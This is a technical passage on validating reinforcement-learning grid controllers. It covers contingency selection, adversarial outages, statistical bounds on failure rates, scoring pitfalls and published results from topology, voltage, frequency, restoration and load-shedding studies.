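The list of failures should begin with the loss of each component, one at a time (N-1 failures). Random selection is a poor substitute because it leaves many components untested. In a network with 3,400 branches (lines and transformers), 3,400 random draws would miss about 1,250 branches. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators, that test environments should cover every N-1 failure or use adversaries tailored to the method under test, instead of relying on random ones.

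Simulating single failures doesn't show what happens when two components fail together, and some pairs are far more likely to fail together than others. Rezaei and colleagues assume that lines fail independently, about once a year each, and stay out for an hour. On those figures, the chance that a given pair is out at a given moment is about 1 in 77 million. If both lines hang from the same towers, and a tower failure takes out both for an hour once in 50 years, the chance rises to 1 in 438,000, about 175 times higher. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) therefore uses the joint probability of the branches failing. Engineers who know which circuits share towers, busbars or protection can add those pairs to the tests by name.

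An adversary is software that chooses damaging outages. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes a fairly simple one that RTE used in a competition. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, favouring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. The adversary in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) cuts heavily loaded lines at regular intervals to imitate an unfolding natural disaster. The repeated cuts test whether the controller can cope with a second loss while the grid is still weakened by the first.

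*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) went further and trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, so it learned which line to cut, and when, based on how that controller responds. It can therefore strike when the controller's own actions have left the grid vulnerable, which a fixed list of outages may never do. In the main comparison, it blacked out the grid sooner than random outages did for every controller. However, it could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and those excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which a utility would have to include in its own tests. A utility also could not estimate a failure rate from the results, because the adversary ignores how likely each outage is.

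In all these tests, the controller receives correct data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, instead corrupt the controller's input while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. Their random version imitates SCADA faults. At each step it may corrupt one reading of generation, load or line flow, replacing it with zero in 20% of cases and multiplying it by a random error in the rest. Each fault lasts half an hour on average. A second version shifts readings in the direction that makes the controller's best action look worse, by up to 10%, which ordinary state estimation reportedly misses. A third learns when to attack and which readings to falsify. The controller kept more than 90% of its normal performance under most of the random faults but less than 30% under the learned attacks.

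Testers should also combine data faults with outages, since the same storm can bring down a line and the communications link that would have reported it. In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators had to deal with line losses while their alarms were not working. Testing the two failures separately would have missed the problem.

### Counting the cases and screening them

A network with 3,400 branches has 3,400 single-branch losses. The number of pairs is

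$$\binom{3400}{2}=\frac{3400\times 3399}{2}=5{,}778{,}300,$$

and there are about 6.5 billion triples. Each has to be combined with many operating states, because a pair that is harmless at night may be disastrous in the afternoon.

Sabot and colleagues cite a study of the French grid that simulated 1,980 contingencies, nearly all of them single losses, in each of 9,870 operating states. The nearly 20 million dynamic simulations took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores, or about 42 seconds on one core for each simulation. At that speed, the same computers would need nearly seven hours to simulate every pair of branch losses on the 3,400-branch network in one operating state, and more than seven and a half years to do so in all 9,870.

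Screening reduces the list with a cheap calculation before the expensive one. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, split the change in a line's flow after the loss of components $a$ and $b$ into three parts:

$$D_{ab}=D_a+D_b+I_{ab}.$$

The first two terms are the effects of each loss alone, and the last is the interference between them. On an N-1 secure grid, the separate effects are usually small, and components far apart hardly interfere. The method therefore calculates an upper bound on each pair's combined effect and drops every pair whose bound is within the limits. On a model of the Polish grid, this cut 5,341,546 line pairs to 5,750, of which 524 were actually dangerous.

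The method provably never drops a dangerous pair, but only in a linear "DC" power-flow model, which leaves out voltage and reactive power. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) warns that approximate models may lose accuracy when the grid is stressed, which is when screening matters most.

The proportion of dangerous cases also depends heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. In the Polish example, it is about 0.01% of pairs. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) classified 9.85% of 57,122 single and double losses as unstable. The grids differ, but so do the criteria. The 2025 analysis counted any loss that split the grid into islands or made it prone to growing oscillations, while the Polish line screening ignored islanding.

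Screening can miss dangerous outages when the grid has a learned controller. It identifies outages that would harm the grid in its present arrangement, but a topology controller keeps changing that arrangement. A controller can also turn a harmless outage into a serious one by responding badly, and a screen based only on the grid will have discarded that outage. Testers should also run a random sample of the discarded cases.

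Another approach searches directly for failures. Rezaei and colleagues start with 80 simultaneous outages, which almost always cause a blackout. They then try random subsets of 40, 20 and so on, each time keeping one that still causes a blackout, until five outages remain. Finally, they check combinations of those five to find the smallest set that causes a blackout. On a Polish model with 2,896 branches, the search found all 540 pairs that blacked out at least 5% of the load. It also found 38,212 triples in which all three outages were needed to cause such a blackout. Ordinary random sampling found 440 of the pairs and 41 such triples.

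### What a clean record proves

Suppose the controller passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a controller that passes 5,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.06%. If it makes one decision every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, that rate would mean about 63 bad decisions a year.

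| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Bad decisions a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,051 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 63 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 315,360 | 0.00095% | 1 |

The true number may be zero, and many bad decisions would do little harm. But if one of the 5,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 100 bad decisions a year. Few real faults occur during a live trial, so it cannot provide nearly as many tests.

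The rule assumes that the test cases are drawn at random from the mix of conditions the controller will meet in service, that the twin correctly identifies bad decisions, and that nobody changes the controller afterwards. The mix matters because many controllers act only when a line is close to its limit, so tests drawn from quiet nights would be almost worthless. If a line is that close to its limit in one interval out of 50, the controller makes about 2,100 real decisions a year, and 5,000 clean tests drawn from those moments would be consistent with at most 1.3 bad ones a year.

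Independence is the assumption that testers most easily break. A developer can produce 5,000 cases by taking 20 outages and varying the loads 250 times for each. If the controller handles a given outage correctly at one load level, it probably does so at slightly different levels too, so the later runs add little. A standard correction for grouped data is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r},$$

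where $m$ is the number of tests in each group and $r$ is the correlation between results within a group. With $m=250$ and $r=0.5$, the 5,000 tests are worth about 40, and the upper bound is roughly 7.5% instead of 0.06%. Even that assumes the 20 outages were a random selection. Consecutive steps of one simulated week have the same problem: there are 2,016 of them, but they are nowhere near 2,016 independent tests.

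Importance sampling spends more tests where failure is likely and then corrects for having done so. If condition $x$ occurs in service with probability $f(x)$ and in the test set with probability $g(x)$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose storms occupy 1% of hours, but the tester devotes 1,000 of 2,000 tests to them. Each storm failure then counts as 0.02 of a failure. If the controller fails 40 storm tests and no calm ones, the estimated rate is 0.04%. An ordinary sample of 2,000 would have included about 20 storm hours, and quite possibly no failure at all.

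Calm hours also need careful testing, because a controller that passes 1,000 calm tests without a failure could still have a 0.3% failure rate in calm weather, which would add far more to the overall failure rate than storms do. Sabot and colleagues point out a related danger in methods that use an early batch of tests to decide where to concentrate later ones. If the first batch misses an unsafe region, later batches become less and less likely to find it.

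They also noticed that a common stopping rule breaks down when every result is clean. Testers often stop once the standard error is small, but if the first few runs of a contingency all show no consequences, the measured variance is zero and testing stops at once. Their remedy is to assume, for each contingency, that the standard error could be as large as

$$f\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+3\left(\frac{b}{n}\right)^2}.$$

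Here $f$ is how often the contingency occurs, $n$ is the number of tests, $s^2$ is the measured variance of the consequences, and $b$ is the gap between the worst possible consequence, such as a complete blackout, and the average so far. The second term comes from the rule of three and stays above zero even if no test has had a bad outcome. It was larger than the first term for most contingencies in the 73-bus test, so plain random sampling was the most effective method there.

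### What counts as a pass

All these calculations depend on how failure is defined, and an average score is a bad definition. Omnes and colleagues compare ways of scoring N-1 security. At each step they simulate the loss of each attackable line and score it 1 if nothing overloads and 0 otherwise. If one loss in ten causes an overload, the grid is insecure under the N-1 rule, but its average score is 0.9. The worst-case score is 0. Their compromise puts 95% of the weight on the worst 20% of losses, which would give about 0.22 of the maximum.

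That score measures only how well the controller prepared the grid, because it ignores anything the controller does after the loss. A separate test should let the controller respond. A controller that relies on quick corrections may score poorly on the first test but well on the second. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the equipment can tolerate the overload.

Testers should record how deep a violation is and how long it lasts. *RL2Grid* counts the steps in which a line is overloaded, so a line at 1.01 times its limit counts the same as one at 1.5 times. In the simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used, a line 50% over its limit trips in five seconds, so a controller that acts every five minutes would have no chance to correct the overload. Marchesini and colleagues are stricter about loss of supply and islanding, allowing none, but they permit a limited total of overloads.

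For fault restoration, the natural measures are how many customers lose power and for how long. Testers should also count unsafe proposals that a safety check blocked. *FLARE* (2026), a test of language-model agents on feeder restoration, reports 15,706 rejected proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. The simulator carried out none of the unsafe ones, so a score based only on the state of the feeder would not have counted them.

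The number of switching operations also needs a limit. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. In tests by Tjhay and colleagues, random measurement faults left the total reward mostly intact but made the controller act more often. Van der Sar and colleagues also record how many substations the controller moves away from their normal arrangement and how long it takes to compute a decision.

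Combining all this into one number can hide a serious failure. In the RTE competitions, a score of −100 means an immediate blackout, 0 matches the result of doing nothing, 80 means completing the scenario, and 100 also requires minimal energy losses. When Omnes and colleagues compared controllers without an opponent, the highest scorer had failed a scenario outright but offset this by saving energy elsewhere.

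Comparing a controller with doing nothing is essential because many test cases need no action, and surviving those is no evidence that the controller helps. Van der Sar and colleagues also recommend a "greedy" baseline, which simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the best. It is slow on large grids but hard to beat. A utility's most important comparison is with its existing controller or operating procedure, on exactly the same cases. Suppose the existing controller fails 20 cases out of 1,000 and the learned one fails 15, with only three failures in common. The learned controller then handles 17 cases that the existing one failed, but fails 12 that the existing one handled. The utility should examine those 12 before it treats the lower total as an improvement.

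There is no agreed pass mark. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power, rail and air traffic control, has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. Tjhay and colleagues, whose work is part of that project, leave the thresholds for safe operation to future research. A utility therefore has to set its own thresholds, and should do so before seeing any results, because a developer who can choose among dozens of measures afterwards could find some on which almost any controller looks good.

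### Keeping test cases out of training

A controller can pass a case it has trained on by memorizing the right action, without learning a rule that works on other cases. Van der Sar and colleagues use 80% of their episodes for training, 10% for testing and 10% for a final validation. Each episode has to stay whole within one of these sets, because a controller trained on data from 14:00 on a certain Tuesday has practically seen the answer for 14:05 that day.

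Outages are harder to split into training and test sets, because a utility will want the finished controller to have trained on every single-component outage. One way round this is to train a second copy without some of the outages, then test it on them to estimate how the controller would respond to an unanticipated failure. As another precaution, *FLARE* uses changes to network layout, loading and local generation that date from after the benchmark was frozen, so nobody could have tuned the benchmark to them.

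Test cases also become less useful with reuse. When a controller fails three tests out of 5,000, the developer will study the failures, retrain the controller and run the tests again. If all 5,000 now pass, the rule of three no longer applies, because the developer has used the test set to choose the controller. The bound of 0.06% requires passing 5,000 new cases, preferably ones the utility has kept from the developer. New cases on the same twin still won't show whether the controller has learned to exploit an error in the twin, so at least some of them should run on a separately built model.

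## How do learned controllers perform in simulated failures?

A learned controller can keep a simulated 14-bus grid running for almost a month, but the same algorithm lasts about a day on a harder 118-bus grid. Results are easiest to compare for topology control, because many researchers use the same simulator, Grid2Op, while those working on fault restoration and load shedding tend to set up their own tests.

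### Standard algorithms over a simulated month

In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms on four grids. The team included engineers from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. Each episode simulates a month of operation in about 8,000 five-minute steps, and ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes cut off. The survival rate is the average share of the month that the controller completes.

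Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the strongest of the algorithms on the small grid. It adjusts the policy directly but limits the size of each update, because a large change can ruin a working policy. The researchers ran it alone and with two simple rules. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those periods to return substations to their normal arrangement, one at a time.

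| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and surprise outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, surprise outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the last of these grids, PPO alone kept the grid running for about a day on average, and adding the recovery rule extended that to nearly eight days. These scores come from the easiest setting, in which the controller chooses among 50 topology actions instead of the full 73,328. The researchers selected the 50 by simulating actions for 72 hours and ranking them by how long the grid survived, so much of the search for good actions happened before training.

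The idle rule often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On the 14-bus grid, it raised the score of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, from 0.07 to 0.86. Without the rule, a controller has to make a choice at each of the 8,000 steps, although most need no action, and each unnecessary switching operation risks an overload.

A controller would score 0.99 even if one month in 50 ended in a blackout halfway through. If the simulated months were typical of a real grid, that would mean a blackout about every four years.

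The low scores on the larger grids may partly reflect short training. Each run had a 48-hour limit, and the versions with rules completed fewer steps because checking the rules takes computing time. Scores also depended on the type of control. Replacing topology control with redispatch and curtailment (ordering wind and solar plants to produce less) raised PPO's score from 0.04 to 0.25 on the hardest grid but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.17 on the 14-bus grid.

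### When safety constraints made training worse

Marchesini and colleagues also tried to build safety into the training. They used a version of PPO that maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d_c\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on violations and the other symbols are those of the constrained problem described earlier, with $d_c$ the allowance for violations. Training raises $\lambda$ while the controller breaks the constraint and lowers it again when the controller complies.

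The researchers tested two constraints separately on the 14-bus grid: a ban on unmet demand and islanding, and a limit on total overloads. Under either constraint, the controllers struggled to keep the grid running and had more severe overloads than controllers trained without constraints. The researchers suspect that adding the constraint made the problem too hard to optimise.

The ban on unmet demand and islanding sets the allowance at zero, so every blackout breaks the constraint and $\lambda$ keeps growing for as long as the controller sometimes fails. A controller fails all the time at the start of training, so the penalty may become so large that the controller gets little useful guidance from the rest of the reward.

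This result means that a utility can't treat a constraint in the training objective as evidence that the finished controller will respect it. The test covered only one algorithm on one small grid, so it doesn't show that constrained training always backfires.

### Agents built for topology control

Specialised agents do considerably better than the general-purpose algorithms PPO and DQN. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method developed for board games. When a line reaches 98% of its limit, the controller runs up to 250 simulations of possible action sequences before each decision, concentrating on those that look most promising.

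They compared it with other methods on a 14-bus grid, over episodes of 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Controller | Share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology control | 40.3% |
| PPO, trained in stages of increasing difficulty | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and added rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 98.4% |

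DQN performed much worse than doing nothing. Plain PPO scored 40.3% here and 74% in *RL2Grid*, although both grids have 14 buses. The tests used different action sets and scenarios, so their percentages aren't comparable.

The 98.4% is the best performance reached during training, averaged over four runs. Reporting the peak tends to overstate a controller's performance. Reaching it took about 40 million training steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for the tuned PPO agent.

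It's not clear how much of the success comes from learning. Zetto and colleagues also ran the search without a learned policy or value estimate to guide it, and the controller still survived 7,220 steps, nearly 90% of the total. Most of the success seems to come from searching ahead in the simulator. Performance also depended on the reward. A simple reward based only on survival worked far better than one that combined several objectives, which reached 4,484 steps.

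This kind of search depends on an accurate model, which van der Sar and colleagues point out is often unavailable. In these tests the controller both planned and acted in Grid2Op. On a real grid it would plan in the twin, and a wrong impedance or switch position there would affect every sequence it considered.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to reduce the amount of simulation. They trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after each possible action. When the grid comes close to its limits, the controller keeps only the actions with the lowest predicted loading, 512 out of 73,357 on the largest grid. It then chooses among them with probability

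$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\left(\ell(a)-\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat\rho(a)\right),$$

where $\ell(a)$ is the learned policy's own score for action $a$, $\hat\rho(a)$ is the predicted highest loading, and $\beta/\tau$ sets how much that prediction counts. Suppose the policy scores two actions equally, the predicted loadings are 0.9 and 1.1, and $\beta/\tau$ is 10. The controller is then about seven times as likely to choose the action that avoids the overload.

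On a 14-bus grid, this method kept the grid running for all 2,017 steps of every test week, as did a program that simulated every available action one step ahead. On a 36-bus grid, it lasted an average of 1,774 steps, compared with 1,391 for PPO. The 118-bus grid was far harder because an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at a time.

| Controller, 118-bus grid | Average steps survived | Share of the week | Decision time per step |
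|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13 | 0.7% | 0.006 ms |
| PPO | 113 | 6% | 18 ms |
| Dogoulis and Cordy's method | 435 | 22% | 32 ms |
| LJN, topology control only | 718 | 36% | 81 ms |

Even LJN, a specialised agent adapted from the winning entry in a 2023 competition, kept the grid running for an average of only two and a half days of the week, although Dogoulis and Cordy used a version without its redispatch functions. Their own method could take only one switching action at a time, while the rules allowed switching up to one line and one substation in each of three areas. They tested on only five weeks, so the averages could change noticeably with a different five weeks.

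*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists several other approaches from 2025 to handling the huge number of actions, beyond those in *RL2Grid* and these two studies. One controller imitates good actions found by simulation, and another divides the choice among coordinated agents.

### A strong result without learning

A controller with no learned rule produced one of the best results on the 118-bus grid. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios, or 91%, in a competition run for the AI4REALNET project (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*).

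The controller uses fast approximations to find promising actions, then simulates each one for ten minutes ahead with a full power-flow calculation. One of the approximations estimates the flow on line $\ell$ after line $e$ opens:

$$f_\ell^{(e)}=f_\ell+L_{\ell,e}\,f_e.$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_e$ are the present flows, and $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of line $e$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$ when line $e$ is opened. For the two parallel lines carrying 200 and 100 megawatts, the share is 1, so opening the first puts all 300 megawatts on the second. Before running the full simulation, the controller discards line openings that would cause an overload according to this estimate. It also solves an optimisation problem to choose changes to generators, batteries and renewable output, and combines these changes with topology actions when the simulation shows a benefit.

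Part of its success may come from a loophole. The competition's simulated opponent schedules an attack in each region about every 32 hours on average and chooses one line from a fixed list. If any listed line is already out of service, the opponent cancels the attack, which still counts as one of those scheduled. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had the controller keep one listed line disconnected in each region while the grid was lightly loaded.

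On a real grid, a storm can still hit when a line is already out, so this tactic would weaken the network without preventing anything. The researchers worked it out from the rules and say that it depends on them. But a learned controller could discover the same tactic by trial and error, since it would raise the reward, and a developer who looked only at the survival rate would see an improvement.

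It is still unclear what learning adds. The rollout controller's 91% does not prove that it is better than the learned agents, because they ran different tests with different controls. The usual argument for a learned policy is speed. On Dogoulis and Cordy's 36-bus grid, simulating every action took an average of 184 milliseconds per step, while their method took less than one millisecond. Both are tiny fractions of a five-minute interval. Speed could matter more on a grid with thousands of buses or when a utility wants to examine many contingencies at each step, but these tests do not show that advantage.

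### What the simulator leaves out

Marchesini and colleagues list several ways Grid2Op, and therefore *RL2Grid*, differs from actual grid operation. Real transmission systems can have thousands of buses, and the benchmark's load and generation data are synthetic. The simulator lets the controller connect any piece of equipment to either busbar, while real substations limit which connections are possible and how many a busbar can take.

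The treatment of overloads is also unrealistic. In *RL2Grid*, a line trips if it stays overloaded for more than two steps. Operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, so the researchers suggest that future benchmarks penalize overloads more realistically. The current rule could make scores too low or too high. An operator might shed load or order expensive redispatch to avoid a cascade that ends the simulated episode, but might also reject an action that leaves a line overloaded for ten minutes.

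Other gaps concern how operators work. Some choose topology and redispatch together, and others choose them separately. Whether maintenance requires people on site or can be done remotely also affects what the control room may switch. The researchers also want better models of batteries and of phase-shifting transformers, which steer power from one path to another.

*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024), a survey of papers up to May 2024, found similar problems in research that combines reinforcement learning with graph neural networks, which represent the grid as connected nodes. The usual test grids leave out equipment such as inverter controls and transformer tap changers. Hassouna and colleagues judged the field to be mainly at the proof-of-concept stage. The survey predates the agents described above, which score higher but were tested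 on much the same kind of simulated grid.

The length of the test also matters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), which adds a safety check to a learned controller, caps each episode at 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. A perfect survival rate over that period would be weak evidence that the controller could survive a month.

### Voltage control on a real operator's model

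*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a model closer to an actual network. Several of the researchers work for ISO New England, and they started with its breaker-level model of about 21,000 buses. Merging buses joined only by breakers reduced it to roughly 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

The researchers tested the effect of model error on two smaller grids, one with 14 buses and a synthetic one with 200. They trained controllers on an exact model, on models with one line's impedance wrong by 8% or 20%, and on a model with random errors of up to 20% on every line. They then tested all the controllers on the exact model. They used 10,000 episodes for training and 5,000 for testing.

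On the 200-bus grid, the controllers trained on wrong models cleared voltage violations almost as well as the one trained on the exact model, usually in a single step. When the reward also included energy losses, the model errors somewhat affected how well the controllers reduced those losses.

This tolerance is plausible for voltage. If the power flowing through a line lowers the voltage by 3%, a 20% error in impedance changes the drop by only about 0.6 percentage points, and the permitted band is 10 points wide. Line loading can be more sensitive to such errors. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, changing the ratio of their impedances from 2 to 2.4 turned an acceptable flow into an overload. The test also covered only wrong values for lines already in the model, whereas the main errors in the 1996 model of the western American grid were missing or badly simplified controls.

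Shi and colleagues next tested the controllers on outages. On the 200-bus grid, they disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines in turn, with 20,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. On the New England model, they simulated 20 selected outages, each removing one or two components. In some of those cases, the outage itself removed the voltage violation before the controller acted, so they did not test the controller.

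The most interesting test used ten outages that had not appeared in training. The controller cleared every voltage violation in one step across 5,000 scenarios on the New England model, which is good evidence that it had not just memorised an action for each outage. But ten outages are a small sample from a network with about 3,400 branches, and each accounts for roughly 500 scenarios. If results for the same outage have a correlation of 0.5, correcting for this grouping reduces the 5,000 scenarios to the equivalent of about 20 independent ones. A failure rate of up to 14% would then be consistent with seeing no failures. The researchers also chose the outages for variety and difficulty instead of drawing them at random.

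The tests support the conclusion that a voltage controller can tolerate moderate impedance errors and handle some new outages when its measurements are correct and its commands take effect as expected. They do not prove the controllers' "suitability for real-world power grid management", although the paper says they do. Every test, including those on the New England model, took place in a simulator, and no controller received live measurements or sent a command to equipment. The paper also compares the learned algorithms only with each other, not with the conventional methods that operators use to control voltage.

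A controller can also pass the voltage test in an impractical way. On the 200-bus grid, the controller could change the taps on 17 transformers while they carried load. One agent that got no reward for leaving equipment alone moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases and 16 of them in another 7,223. It corrected the voltage, but with far more wear on the equipment than an operator would probably accept.

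Adding a reward for each unchanged transformer reduced the movement, but by very different amounts across agents. At the strongest setting, one agent never moved more than 11 transformers, another moved exactly 11 in 73% of cases, and a third sometimes moved 14.

The researchers listed extreme levels of renewable generation and the gap between simulation and operation as future work. ISO New England has since published its method, described earlier, for checking models of solar and wind plants against recorded faults. The method addresses a kind of model error that the 2024 voltage tests left out, but it checks the plant models, not the learned controller.

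### Five training runs, five different controllers

*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), an older study of the East China grid, shows most clearly how much results can depend on a single training run. The controller had to replace power lost when a direct-current link failed, without overloading the connections between provinces.

The researchers used operating data from May to August 2021 for a grid with 4,463 buses, 5,686 lines and 579 generators. They varied the loads by up to 10% and simulated partial and complete failures of two direct-current links. This gave them 100,000 snapshots for training and 20,000 for testing.

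They then trained the same algorithm five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

| Training run | Test cases with an overload left | Success rate | Average reduction in energy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 3.03% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 3.07% |
| 3 | 68 | 99.66% | 1.83% |
| 4 | 86 | 99.57% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 16 | 99.92% | 2.80% |

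All five controllers balanced the lost power in every case, and each took less than 20 milliseconds to decide. But if a utility approved the algorithm because of run 1 and then installed the controller from run 4, that controller would fail in about one case out of 233. The utility has to validate the particular trained policy it intends to use, and validate it again after retraining, even if the developer changed only the data.

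Zhou and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and recommend training several agents and choosing the best, then running more than one in service and combining or checking their decisions before acting on the grid. The chosen agent would then need testing on new cases. Running several agents helps only if they fail in different cases, and the paper does not report how many of the 68, 86 and 16 failures occurred in the same cases.

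The training used the same kind of adjustable penalty that failed in *RL2Grid*, and here it worked reasonably well. But the tasks are very different. The East China controller made one set of adjustments to generators, while the *RL2Grid* controller had to make thousands of switching decisions. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the constraint, so the results don't show how much it contributed. In their conclusion, they refer to "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints", although three of the five controllers left overloads in the test.

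The comparison with existing practice favors the learned controller because the baseline includes only the initial conventional response. In the baseline, generators made up the lost power in proportion to their reserves, which left one to three overloads in each of the 20,000 cases. In practice, according to the same paper, dispatchers then adjust the generators several times until the flows are acceptable. A fairer test would let the conventional method finish and compare its time and cost with the learned controller's.

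The word "frequency" can also mislead, because the controller's reward measures whether generators make up the missing power, not how frequency moves in the seconds after the loss. A controller can balance total power even if the grid would have shed load before reaching that balance. Checking whether load shedding would occur requires a dynamic simulation.

### Restoring supply after a fault

When a learned controller restores power after a fault, each switch it closes changes which switches it can safely close next, and it may have to decide which customers get power first. The usual test grids are small distribution feeders published by the engineering society IEEE.

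*Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses a modified 13-node feeder. Its controller is a neural network that chooses each action from the sequence of earlier ones. The researchers ran it 50 times and compared it with PPO and A2C, another standard learning algorithm. A2C repeatedly settled on poor solutions that restored between 1,000 and about 3,007 kilowatts. PPO's results varied more but were better overall, and the paper's controller did best.

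This is a useful comparison of learning algorithms but weak evidence that they would work for restoration in practice. The best solution has only two intermediate steps, and the researchers set one of the method's parameters to 2 for that reason. After a real storm, nobody would know the length of the best solution in advance. A conventional program could probably check every possible sequence on such a small problem, so comparing the method with an optimal solution or existing FLISR software would be more informative.

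*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) has a more realistic design. Its controller decides where to send repair crews as new damage reports arrive. The tests use a 13-bus feeder with three to nine crews and a 123-bus feeder with six to 18. Simulated hurricanes of categories 2 to 4 cause the damage. The crews must use roads that are still open, work 12-hour shifts and take breaks.

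Several features of this design would be worth copying. The controller is tested on different random storms from those used in training. Before it chooses an action, a separate check removes any that would break an electrical limit or a crew's working-hours limit. The comparison includes an optimisation method and simple dispatch rules. The measures include the energy customers went without, how long clinics and water pumps waited for power, and how long each decision took. The controller dispatches people, though, so the results would not show whether it could safely operate switches by itself.

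*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) cites at least eight earlier learned restoration methods, including some that coordinate several agents or form temporary islands supplied by local generation. The evidence is still weaker than that for overload relief. Grid2Op gives topology researchers shared grids and opponents, and their competitions have produced strong specialised agents to compare new methods with. The restoration tests described here use different faults, controls and measures, so a good score in one is weak evidence of how a controller would perform in another.

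Learned controllers also have to improve on conventional FLISR, which already works quickly on real networks. A single fault with one obvious tie switch leaves little room for improvement, so the most useful tests would involve several faults at once.

### Shedding load in an emergency

PNNL's HADREC project is one of several efforts to apply reinforcement learning to emergency load shedding. A common test problem is delayed voltage recovery after a short circuit. The fault pulls the voltage down, which stalls air conditioner motors. Protective equipment removes the fault, but the stalled motors keep drawing large currents, which hold the voltage down for several more seconds. If this continues, other equipment can disconnect and the outage can spread.

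When voltage drops, utilities commonly disconnect blocks of customers according to fixed voltage rules. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such rules can cut off more customers than necessary, including essential ones. Its learned controller receives the voltage at selected buses and the amount of load still connected at each bus it controls, so it can stop disconnecting customers once the voltage starts to recover.

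How urgently the controller must act depends on the time since the fault as well as the voltage. A voltage of 0.85 per unit might be acceptable half a second after a fault but not three seconds after it. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore gives the controller the difference between the measured voltage and the level required at that moment, instead of the voltage alone.

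Coordination is another difficulty. Suppose two neighbouring areas both have low voltage, and disconnecting 100 megawatts of load in either would be enough to save both. Two local controllers acting separately may each disconnect 100 megawatts, twice as much as needed. A central controller could avoid this, but it depends on fast communication with many substations. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a compromise in which a higher-level policy coordinates local ones. It warns that uncoordinated local controllers can disconnect too much load in one place and still leave voltage too low in another.

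Training for such emergencies requires dynamic simulations that include the stalling motors. At 42 seconds per simulation, as in the French study cited earlier, 10,000 training episodes would take nearly five days on one processor core. The 2022 paper makes training more efficient with model-based learning, in which the controller learns partly from an approximate model of how the grid responds. Engineers then have to check this model too, because if it underestimates how many air conditioners will stall, the controller may learn to shed too little load.

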